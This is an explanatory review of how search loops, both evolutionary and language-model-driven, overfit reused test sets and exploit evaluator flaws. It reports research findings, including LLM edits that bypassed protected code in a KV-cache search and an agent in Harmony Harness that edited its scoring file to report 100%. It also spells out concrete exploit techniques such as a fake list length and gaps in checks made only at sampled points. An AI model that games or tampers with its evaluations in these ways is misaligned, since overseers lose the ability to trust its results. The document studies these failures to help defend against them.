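Most rewrites do harm, so a loop might do better if it accepted fewer of them. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules. The first accepted a change only if it beat the current instruction by a statistically significant margin. The second applied the threshold formula, extended to allow for shared errors, with values from a pilot run. The third chose the winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

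None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. The split-half rule finished 1.6 points behind, which could be chance. The significance test gave up most of the available gain on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

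Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may become stricter by itself. An instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score on the selection set, and a new version has to beat that score. This effect, which they call lock-in, blocks some harmful changes but may also keep a lucky instruction in place over a better one. The data fit this account, since the measured gains of changes accepted later in a run were inflated by less than the formula predicts for fresh items. But the study did not isolate the mechanism, and in the one setting where the researchers drew new selection items every round, the final result did not improve.

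The study also covers two published prompt optimizers. One of them, GEPA, evolves instructions and returns the one with the best score on a validation set, which it reuses throughout the search. With 16 validation items, the gain estimated from its scores was 38.8 points on TREC, and the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the estimated gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the estimated and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

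Yet GEPA's real gain did not grow with the size of the validation set, even in longer runs. At the same budget of evaluations, the 16-item version had accumulated 91 programs and the 256-item version only 9. This is consistent with the trade-off in the table above, since testing many candidates on a small set can work as well as testing a few on a large one. MIPROv2, the other optimizer, chose from largely the same pool of instructions regardless of the size of the validation set. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with the larger set and 5.8 with the smaller one.

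Correcting the reported gain is easier than correcting the search. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, the average bias disappeared. A single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains. All of these experiments optimize written instructions for small models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to loops that write code.

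### What reusing one test set adds

The formulas above assume fresh test items for every decision, but most loops reuse the same set, so a search can adapt to those particular items.

As an extreme example, suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and each candidate is a list of 100 random answers. A loop that scores 100 of these lists and keeps the best will report an accuracy of about 62%. Another loop starts with one list, changes each answer in turn, and keeps the changes that raise the score. After trying all 100 changes, it will report 100%. Neither loop would do better than guessing on new questions.

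Both loops use about the same number of evaluations. The second does so much better on the test because each score reveals one correct answer and the next candidate builds on it. The field of adaptive data analysis studies how to bound this kind of overfitting. For its results on reused test sets, Hu and Tang cite two 2015 works, *The reusable holdout* by Dwork and colleagues and *The Ladder* by Blum and Hardt, which covers machine-learning competition leaderboards. Both present methods that limit how much a searcher can learn about the test set from the scores.

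Real loops seem to stay far from the extreme. In Hu and Tang's main study, inflation with 16 items averaged 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds, compared with about 9 points for changes accepted in the first round. One reason may be that an instruction of about a hundred words has little room for memorized answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) addresses this question for agents that develop machine-learning models and check each one against the same validation data. It notes that the gap between validation and true performance can in principle be large, and connects the small gap in ordinary research to compression.

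A counting argument shows why short descriptions should help. If 20 bits can specify any candidate a search could return, there are only about a million possible candidates. However the search uses its feedback, its winner cannot be more overrated than the most overrated of that million, whose error averages at most about 26 points when *e* is 5. By contrast, the list of 100 answers takes 100 bits, which is enough to store the whole test.

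Reuse also makes it unclear what the winning score measures. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the winner's performance on the items used to find it from how well the whole procedure would do if someone ran it again and used the result on fresh data. Only the second matters to a user. To estimate it more closely, they freeze a shortlist when the search ends and repeatedly split a separate pool of items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. They tested this on eleven open-weight models with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that correcting for selection could change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

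### Rare but very large errors

Bell-shaped errors are rarely many times larger than usual, but a fault in an evaluation harness can produce an error of any size. Suppose *s* and *e* are still 2 and 5, but one candidate in a thousand, regardless of its quality, triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score. With 100 candidates, the fault usually doesn't occur, and the winner's true lead averages 1.7 points. With 1,000 candidates, the lead would average 2.4 without the fault, but it averages only 1.0 because the winner is usually a candidate of ordinary quality that triggered the fault. Searching ten times as many candidates has made the result worse, and even with 10,000 candidates the true lead averages only 1.1.

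*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extreme values are more common than any exponential curve allows. The paper treats the proxy score as the sum of true quality *V* and error *X*. Under four conditions, as the score threshold rises, the average true quality of the candidates above it approaches the average of all candidates, so extreme selection achieves nothing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

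- The error is independent of true quality.
- True quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
- Very high true quality is sufficiently rarer than very large error. In symbols, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) must tend to zero as *t* grows, for some *p* greater than 1.

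A companion theorem applies when errors are independent and have very light tails, as bell-shaped errors do. In that case, if true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. Whether noise imposes a ceiling therefore depends more on how common extreme errors are than on the typical size of an error.

The conditions may not hold exactly in practice. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail for real reward models, which a search can also over-optimise. The scores they examined from two such models were mostly consistent with light tails, though one sample was ambiguous. A score with a fixed maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can't strictly be heavy-tailed, although it can behave that way over its range. A speed-up ratio has no such maximum, because if the harness records a running time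 close to zero, the speed-up can be almost any size.

### Machine-learning agents on MLE-bench

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested several search methods in loops that write code. It gave each run 24 hours and used 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agents write programs that train models, and they rank the programs by validation score, measured on parts of the training data that each model has not seen. Medals depend on a separate test set.

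To measure how much noise in validation scores hurts performance, the researchers ran the search as usual but picked the final program by its test score. This raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. When they also used the test score throughout the search, the medal rate was higher than in normal runs by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for an evolutionary search, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy searches.

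Choosing the final program by test score closed the whole gap for the tree and evolutionary searches and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones. Better programs were usually already in the pool, and most of the loss came from the final choice. Taking the three programs with the best validation scores and keeping the one that scored highest on the test set recovered about 10 points. These figures probably overstate what a better method of choosing could achieve, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck, and the same test set is used both to choose the program and to award the medal.

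In longer, 90-hour runs, validation results kept rising while test results eventually fell. Tree search began to decline after about 50 hours, and the better greedy agent peaked at a medal rate of about 53% before it declined. Toledo and colleagues attribute the drop in test results to overfitting. Bell-shaped noise alone would not explain the drop, because under that model more search never lowers true quality.

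In *AIRA2*, an overlapping team (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the problem with agents that chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, but found a different cause. Some programs scored well because of a lucky data split. In other cases, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect score whatever the data, and the search made no further progress. Rare, very large errors like this bug can cancel the benefit of more search.

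The researchers then used the same data split for all candidates, hid the answers from the agents, took scoring out of the agents' control and reserved separate data for choosing the final program. They measured performance by average percentile rank among the human competitors in 30 competitions. Under the old setup, the agents scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. Under the new one, their score rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72. (The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these scores imply.) Choosing the final program by test score would have added only about 4 more points.

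Test performance rose throughout the search when the final program was chosen on the data that guided it, and choosing on unseen data made little difference. If the agents had been memorizing the guiding data, results should have worsened as the search went on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, though they warn that true overfitting could return with more compute. Their new arrangement changed several things at once, so the results don't separate the effect of the fixed split from the effect of taking the scoring away from the agents.

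In the same experiments, upgrading from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1, with the repaired evaluation for both, raised the average rank by 9.7 points at 24 hours and 7.1 points at 72 hours. Repairing the evaluation had raised it more at both times.

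## How evolutionary algorithms find and keep evaluator bugs

When a loop draws independent samples, a bug in the evaluator affects only which candidate the loop returns. An evolutionary loop builds new candidates from high-scoring ones, so the same bug can also change what the loop generates next. Researchers ran into this problem decades before language models could write programs. In a classic evolutionary algorithm, the generator makes random changes, or mutations, to existing candidates and often combines parts of two. The evaluator, called a fitness function in this field, scores the results, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation.

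A mutation first has to produce an exploit by chance. Selection then copies it until its descendants fill the population.

### Discovery and takeover

The formula for the chance of finding at least one correct sample, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also gives the chance of finding at least one exploit. If one new candidate in 10,000 hits an exploit, that chance is 9.5% among 1,000 candidates and 95% among 30,000. A researcher who tests a population of 1,000 for one generation will probably not see the exploit, but a run of 30 generations will very probably produce it.

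Many algorithms choose parents by tournament. They draw *s* candidates at random, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat until they have enough for a new generation. In 1991 Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out how fast the top scorer spreads under this rule. Suppose that the top scorer is an exploit. A tournament picks a candidate without the exploit only if none of its *s* contestants carries it. If *Q* is the share of the population without the exploit, that share falls to *Q*^*s* in the next generation, then to the *s*th power of that, and so on. Starting from one copy among *n* candidates, the exploit fills all but one place after about

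*t* = (ln *n* + ln ln *n*) / ln *s*

generations. For 1,000 candidates and tournaments of two, *t* is 12.75, or about 13.

| Generation | Share of the population with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 64.1% |
| 12 | 98.3% |
| 13 | 99.97% |

Someone who inspects ten random candidates in generation 5 has a 73% chance of seeing no exploits. By generation 12, almost every candidate is an exploit. A larger population gives little protection, since an exploit would fill even a population of a million in about 24 generations. Larger tournaments speed up the takeover. With tournaments of eight, an exploit fills a population of 1,000 in between four and five generations.

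Tournaments compare ranks, so an exploit that barely beats the best genuine candidate spreads as fast as one that scores far higher. Another common rule picks parents in proportion to their scores, so the size of the exploit's advantage affects how fast it spreads. If all other candidates score the same, Goldberg and Deb's solution for that rule implies that an exploit with a 1% advantage needs about 1,400 generations to fill a population of 1,000. An exploit that scores ten times as much as the rest needs six generations.

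These figures describe selection alone. In a real run, mutation breaks some copies of the exploit, and chance can eliminate it while it is still rare. If the algorithm draws contestants at random with replacement, the descendants of a single new exploit die out about one time in five. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies such chance effects, which biologists call genetic drift. Many algorithms always carry the top scorer into the next generation, which guarantees that they keep the exploit.

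Independent sampling can discover an exploit, but the exploit can't take over, because finding it once doesn't make it more likely to appear again. Among 30,000 independent samples, this exploit turns up three times on average. Once it has filled an evolving population, however, every parent carries it. Even if half of all mutations break it, half of the new candidates are exploits, which is 5,000 times the rate under independent sampling.

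Either loop may return an exploit, because both select the highest-scoring candidate. If someone later notices the bug and fixes the evaluator, the independent samples still include about 29,997 candidates that never used the bug, while the evolved population may contain none.

Dividing the population delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. In FunSearch, for example, an exploit can't spread directly between islands. But an island with a high-scoring exploit will survive the periodic restarts, and the restarted islands can copy its top program. If each restarted island copies from a randomly chosen survivor, the number of islands with the exploit doubles on average at every restart.

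### Six cases from evolutionary computation

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted the anecdotes into four categories:

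- misspecified fitness functions, where the score did not measure what the researcher wanted
- unintended debugging, where the search exploited an unknown bug in software or hardware
- legitimate solutions that exceeded the researcher's expectations
- results that resembled something in biology.

Peter Krcah's jumping creatures belong to the first category. Krcah wanted simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could jump as high as possible, so he scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced a creature about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin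 pole. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high.

Karl Sims ran into a similar problem in 1994, when he scored walking creatures by their average speed over ten seconds and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. A slightly taller body picks up slightly more speed as it falls, so selection could reach this exploit in small steps.

Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots to move across the ground in a physics simulator that had a flaw. A simulator moves time forward in steps, and longer steps save computation but are less accurate. This one set the step length by the number of cells in the robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. The search produced robots of only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a corrective force.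 These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along the ground, using energy that had no physical source. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums. The software adjusts the pressure on the drums, and the score rewarded stopping the plane with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he checked the evolutionary algorithm, found nothing wrong, and then examined the simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for the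 computer to store, so the numbers overflowed to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to what would have been a disastrous landing.

In another experiment, researchers were evolving repairs for a faulty program and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when the files were missing. Every other candidate then got a perfect score too, so the exploit didn't have to spread by selection. A single candidate that can alter the evaluation harness can corrupt the scores of a whole population.

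Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

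Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with random ones like those in the main environment, but the rates kept rising. Some programs now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

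Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that depended on quirks of the hardware. He wanted it to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and he scored candidates on a physical reconfigurable chip. After 5,000 generations, one candidate separated the signals perfectly. When he later analysed it, he found that it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Performance fell when he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically.

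Lehman and colleagues place Thompson's circuit among the solutions that exceeded expectations, not among the bugs. That is reasonable if the goal was a circuit for one chip in one room, but if the design was meant to work on other chips, the circuit is an exploit, because the score didn't measure whether it would.

### Why blind mutation is enough

In these cases, neither the candidates nor the process that generated them had any knowledge of the evaluator, though people often call such results cheating and say that Ofria's programs played dead. Random mutation produced a program that happened to stop on certain inputs, so the test did not eliminate it. A random edit produced the program that deleted the target files. An exploit is therefore not evidence of intent or understanding, and using a simple generator does not prevent exploits.

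Whether an evolutionary algorithm settles on an exploit or a genuine solution depends on how often random changes produce each one and how the evaluator scores them. Exploits are often easier to reach. In one evaluation of GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for buggy programs, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. This program is a *degenerate solution*, a trivial or empty candidate that satisfies the scoring rule as written but not its purpose. It was easier to reach than a repair because many different edits can make a program return nothing, while fixing the sorting code would take a specific change.

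When another project limited how much processor time each candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. Lehman and colleagues take both cases from Weimer's 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Language-model loops have since produced exploits too, but these earlier cases show that a search can find them without a language model.

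### How common are exploits?

The stories collected by Lehman and colleagues cannot show how often evolutionary runs go wrong. They asked specifically for surprises and published about a third of what they received, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They argue from the number and variety of the stories that surprises are common, and they say the most frequent kind is probably a gap between what the score was meant to reward and what it actually rewarded. They suggest surveying practitioners, since nobody had measured how common surprises are.

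There is also an opposite bias, because papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the exploits that researchers fixed along the way. The size of either bias is unknown, so the anecdotes show only that many different kinds of flaw have led to exploits.

Many of the surprises were not exploits. Of the collection's 27 titled entries, some of which contain several anecdotes, 16 are in the two categories that do not concern evaluator flaws. For example, Babak Hodjat was testing a system that evolves sets of rules, using a task in which the rules must forward the right input signal. One solution seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat's team assumed that the search had exploited a bug in the scoring, but when they ran the solution on every possible case, it got all of them right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

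Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulator to search for fast ways for a six-legged robot to walk, covering every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

An unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there was an exploit. Hodjat's team could find out because they could test every case. William Punch had no such test when he searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using physicists' model of the forces between them. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which the model allowed. After the physicists fixed the model, the new results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

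### Counting false fixes in program repair

Unlike the anecdotes, automated program repair provides a set of outputs that other researchers could check one by one. GenProg changes a program by deleting statements and copying in others from elsewhere in the same program, then scores each changed version by the number of tests it passes. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

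Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches behind that result. They also examined patches from the related systems RSRepair, which replaces evolution with random search, and AE, which tries to recognise equivalent patches. They first reran the original tests and compared each program's output with the correct output. They then analysed every patch that passed to see whether it fixed the bug.

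| System | Patches examined | Produce correct output on the original tests | Amount to a single deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed two of the 105 bugs. Of its 414 patches, 304 were counted as passing tests they actually failed, because of faults in the evaluation harness. The harness tested patches to the PHP programming language with a script written in PHP and run on the patched version, so a bad patch could disrupt the script meant to catch it. The harness also read only part of the script's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, so it counted some crashes as passes. It accepted 167 wrong PHP patches. The other 137 were for libtiff, an image-processing library, where 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program ended without reporting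 an error but did not check the image.

Most of the 110 patches that passed either deleted code or skipped it by making a function return, or the program exit, early. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so deleting the feature made every test pass. In libtiff, a faulty check against overly large numbers went off when it shouldn't. No test required the check to go off when it should, and the patches removed it. That reopened an earlier version's security hole, which could let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary tasks, such as decompressing files.

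To find out how much of the performance came from deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali deletes code, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, while GenProg did so for 18. Kali's patches were correct for three bugs and GenProg's for two. Kali had at most 1,700 candidates to try for each of its 27 bugs. So for the 24 without a correct patch, at least one candidate in 1,700 was a false fix that passed every test, a much higher rate than the one in 10,000 assumed above.

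Discovery matters more than takeover in these results. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so the only possible improvement was a complete pass, and selection had no intermediate scores to build on. RSRepair's random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg's evolutionary search. For bugs like these, enough random attempts will produce false fixes if the evaluator has gaps.

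The rates may not carry over to other programs. GenProg's developers, not Qi and colleagues, assembled the set of 105 bugs. They meant it to be large and realistic, but 36 of the "bugs" turned out to be deliberate changes in what a program does. Qi and colleagues expect deletion to succeed less often when the tests cover the faulty feature more thoroughly.

The same problem appears outside this set of bugs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) evaluated Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and a third tool, Nopol, on 224 bugs in Java programs. The tools produced 84 different patches that passed the tests, covering 47 of the bugs. Qi and colleagues put the number of patches analysed in that study at 42 rather than 84, and report that only eight of those 42 were undoubtedly correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for judging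 patches with the same tests used to produce them, because this cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that overfits the tests.

Qi and colleagues tried repairing the evaluator. They fixed the harness, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on every combination of bug and random seed that had produced such a patch. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

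Better tests had removed GenProg's false fixes but had not led it to any real ones. Qi and colleagues consider two explanations: GenProg could not write the correct patches, or its search was too inefficient to find them. Results from SPR, a later system, give the first some direct support. SPR can write correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could write only three of those patches. Prophet, which learned from past human fixes what good patches tend to look like, found correct patches for 14. GenProg's patch generator was therefore a severe limit in its own right, which the flawed evaluator had hidden by accepting deletions as repairs.

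## Loopholes found by language-model search in mathematics and algorithm design

GenProg could only delete or copy existing statements, so its false fixes contained no new code. Working from a description of the task and earlier programs with their scores, a language model can write new code and change many lines in one coherent edit. Georgiev and colleagues write that, unlike random changes to characters, AlphaEvolve's edits follow the syntax of the programming language and draw on the logic of the parent program and the user's advice.

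Some exploits need several pieces of code in place at once, so most random edits cannot produce them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a mathematician who used AlphaEvolve describes a candidate that created its own type of list and changed the meaning of the list's length. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible in a square, with no two closer than a set distance. The harness loops through the returned points, checks every pair, and then uses the list's length as the score. Python lets a program define a new type of list and choose what length it returns. A list that holds three well-spaced points but returns a length of one million would pass the distance check and score one million.

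Random edits would have to produce this list's whole definition at once. A half-written version would crash or report its true length, so selection would have no partial progress to reward. A language model can write the definition more easily, since it takes only a few lines and resembles a lot of ordinary Python code. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but that does not prevent this exploit, because the function runs code that arrives with the candidate's output.

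Unlike random mutation, a language model can also follow instructions, so a prompt that forbids a shortcut may prevent some exploits. It is unclear which effect is larger, because none of the studies discussed here compares language-model and random mutation on the same evaluator.

### Relaxed constraints

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They trace the "cheating phenomenon" partly to unreliable answers from cheap language models and partly to constraints that a computer can check only approximately. For example, if a problem requires that a function never be negative, an evaluator may check only selected points because there are infinitely many.

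Suppose the task is to find a function *f* on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at *f*(0) = 1, is never negative, and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator computes the average exactly but checks for negative values only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider the candidates

*f*(*x*) = 1 − *c* sin²(10π*x*).

The sine is zero at every point the evaluator checks, so *f* equals 1 there for any *c*. Between those points, *f* falls as low as 1 − *c* and averages 1 − *c*/2.

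| *c* | Lowest value the evaluator sees | True lowest value | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The function is valid up to *c* = 1. Beyond that it breaks the rule, but the score keeps improving at the same rate, so an evolutionary search can cross the boundary in small steps. A user would probably notice an average of −1, since a function that is never negative can't have a negative average, but an average of 0.25 looks like a good result. Checking 1,001 points instead of 11 would not help, because a function that oscillates 100 times faster has the same averages and passes the finer check.

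AlphaEvolve doesn't need to find this formula, because the search programs it evolves can lower the function wherever that improves the score. They will lower it first at the unchecked points.

Some approximations don't create loopholes. One of the 67 problems concerns how strongly a function must overlap with a reversed and shifted copy of itself. Earlier researchers had searched for good examples among step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. If the intervals are equal, the overlap changes linearly between evenly spaced shifts, so its maximum always occurs at one of them, and checking only those shifts gives the exact answer. Limiting the search to step functions may exclude better functions, but it can't cause the evaluator to accept an invalid one.

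Numerical tolerance creates a similar gap. One of the 67 problems concerns equidistant points in convex polygons. Such a problem might ask for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. Because computers round their results, an evaluator might treat two distances as equal if they differ by less than one millionth, which would be enough to allow the following exploit.

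1. Take a triangle whose sides all have length 1.
2. Cut off each corner, starting each cut one ten-millionth of the way along the two sides that meet there. The result is a hexagon with three long sides and three tiny ones.
3. Measure the distances from any vertex to the four vertices at the other two corners. They range from 0.9999998 to 0.9999999, so the evaluator counts them as equal.

The hexagon would also pass checks that its vertices are distinct and that it is convex, since all its angles are 120°. Smaller cuts would satisfy a stricter tolerance, at least until they became too small for the computer to represent.

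People sometimes relax a constraint because the strict version gives the search too little guidance. One mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found the obvious solutions but then got no feedback on whether it was getting closer to a better one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested accepting solutions that miss some edges and adding a penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

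The size of the penalty determines which solution wins. Suppose six cuts slice every edge, while five cuts miss three edges. With a penalty of 0.1 per missed edge, the five cuts score 5.3 and beat the valid solution's 6. A penalty of 0.5 raises their score to 6.5, so the valid solution wins. The team member recommended a fairly high penalty, and some users also tracked the best score among solutions with no violations.

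Georgiev and colleagues also used a relaxed score for a problem about cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring each arrangement by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting how many touched. Relaxed scores can therefore be worth using, as long as a strict check decides whether the final result counts.

### Unchecked output

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token, or piece of text. For a long prompt, this KV cache can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to look for rules that decide which tokens to discard. Each candidate rule ranks the tokens and returns the positions of those to keep. The evaluator then measures how well a small Llama model does on RULER,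 a set of long-text tasks, using only the remaining tokens.

In one experiment, the researchers ran four searches of 500 iterations each for rules that were supposed to discard 83% of the cache. Two of the searches produced rules that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the model with its whole cache. The researchers found this suspicious, checked which tokens the two rules kept, and saw that both kept all of them.

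The original code rearranged the token positions so that the highest-ranked ones came last, then took as many from the end as the memory budget allowed. In both searches, the language model's edit removed the second step, so the rule returned every position. The evaluator never checked that the number of returned positions matched the budget.

The researchers then restored the missing step and retested both rules with 88% of the cache discarded. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6, so neither search had found an improvement. The exploit had also hidden the difference between the two rules, because a rule's ranking doesn't affect its score when it keeps every token. The search therefore couldn't favor rules with better rankings.

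The edit behind this exploit removed five characters. An algorithm that deletes code at random could have found it, so the exploit did not depend on a language model's ability to write new code.

The second failure occurred in a longer search of 1,500 iterations. The researchers had put the code that selects tokens outside the section marked as editable, with a comment saying that the markers protected it. At iteration 1,073, the best rule had a real score of 90.7, half a point below the best rule the researchers had found by repeatedly redesigning the search. By iteration 1,264, a new rule led with a score of 95.6, but the language model had edited the protected code and dropped the same step as before.

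The search did not keep the genuine rule after the new leader displaced it. Poudel and colleagues treat that earlier rule as the run's result. They found that OpenEvolve's standard prompt contains no instruction that any code is off limits, and that the software doesn't enforce the markers when it applies an edit. They suggest using a model with stronger reasoning, which they think would be more likely to follow the markers, but they did not test this.

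Repairing the evaluator revealed, but did not remove, a limit in the model's ability to discover useful signals. None of the four shorter searches discovered the three signals behind the researchers' best rule, which scored 84.6 in the final test. The longer search reached those signals after the researchers changed the starting program to name them in the section the model was supposed to edit. The researchers completed only one such run, so they can't tell whether its success was luck.

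### Memorised test data

An evaluator can check the output correctly and still reward candidates that work only on its own test cases. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved a coding agent's scaffold, the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. (The paper calls this a harness, but it is separate from the evaluation harness that scores it.) In their main experiments, the agent had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each solution had to pass the project's tests and withstand a known attack.

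In one variant, the model that proposed changes to the scaffold could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that didn't lower the share of solutions passing the project's tests. With the winning scaffold, the agent's solutions passed the tests and blocked the attack on all 30 tasks used for the search, compared with 46.7% of tasks with the original scaffold. But when the researchers examined the agent's code, they found that it was not secure.

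Yu and colleagues do not say which shortcut the agent used. Code that blocks one known attack can still be vulnerable to others, and error messages can reveal a lot about the attack in use. The researchers blame the rule for accepting changes, which relied on scores from the same tasks the search was optimising. They rule out tampering because the evaluation ran in an isolated container and the software restored the scoring files after every edit.

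When the researchers deliberately removed these protections as a test, the agent edited the file that computed the scores, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Random edits had led to a similar exploit in the program that deleted its target files. The result shows that the agent could tamper with its scores when these protections were absent, but not how often agents would do so in other settings.

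The clearest evidence of memorisation came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an existing system that evolves a coding agent's program as a single unit. Several of the scaffolds it produced were hard-coded for the bugs in the search tasks. One assumed that every bug was a read past the end of a block of memory while decoding text. Another always tried a series of fixes for writing past the end of a block. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks that the system kept the changes.

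The researchers tested the evolved scaffolds on 60 more tasks, half with the same types of crash as the search tasks and half with new types. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of solutions that withstood the attack, compared with the original scaffold on the same tasks.

| System | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crashes | New tasks, unfamiliar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
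| Darwin Gödel Machine | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-Harness, using tests and attacks | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, using tests only | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

The middle column is better evidence of overfitting than the last column, which Yu and colleagues emphasise. A scaffold could fail on unfamiliar crashes simply because those tasks need different skills, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain also disappeared on new tasks with familiar crashes. Some of the lost gain is probably due to the winner's curse, since each group has only 30 tasks and one task is worth 3.3 points. The assumptions written into the scaffolds show that memorisation was also involved.

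Harmony Harness also lost part of its gain, but much less. The researchers credit a step in their search that looks for details specific to the benchmark and either replaces them with general methods or stores them separately.

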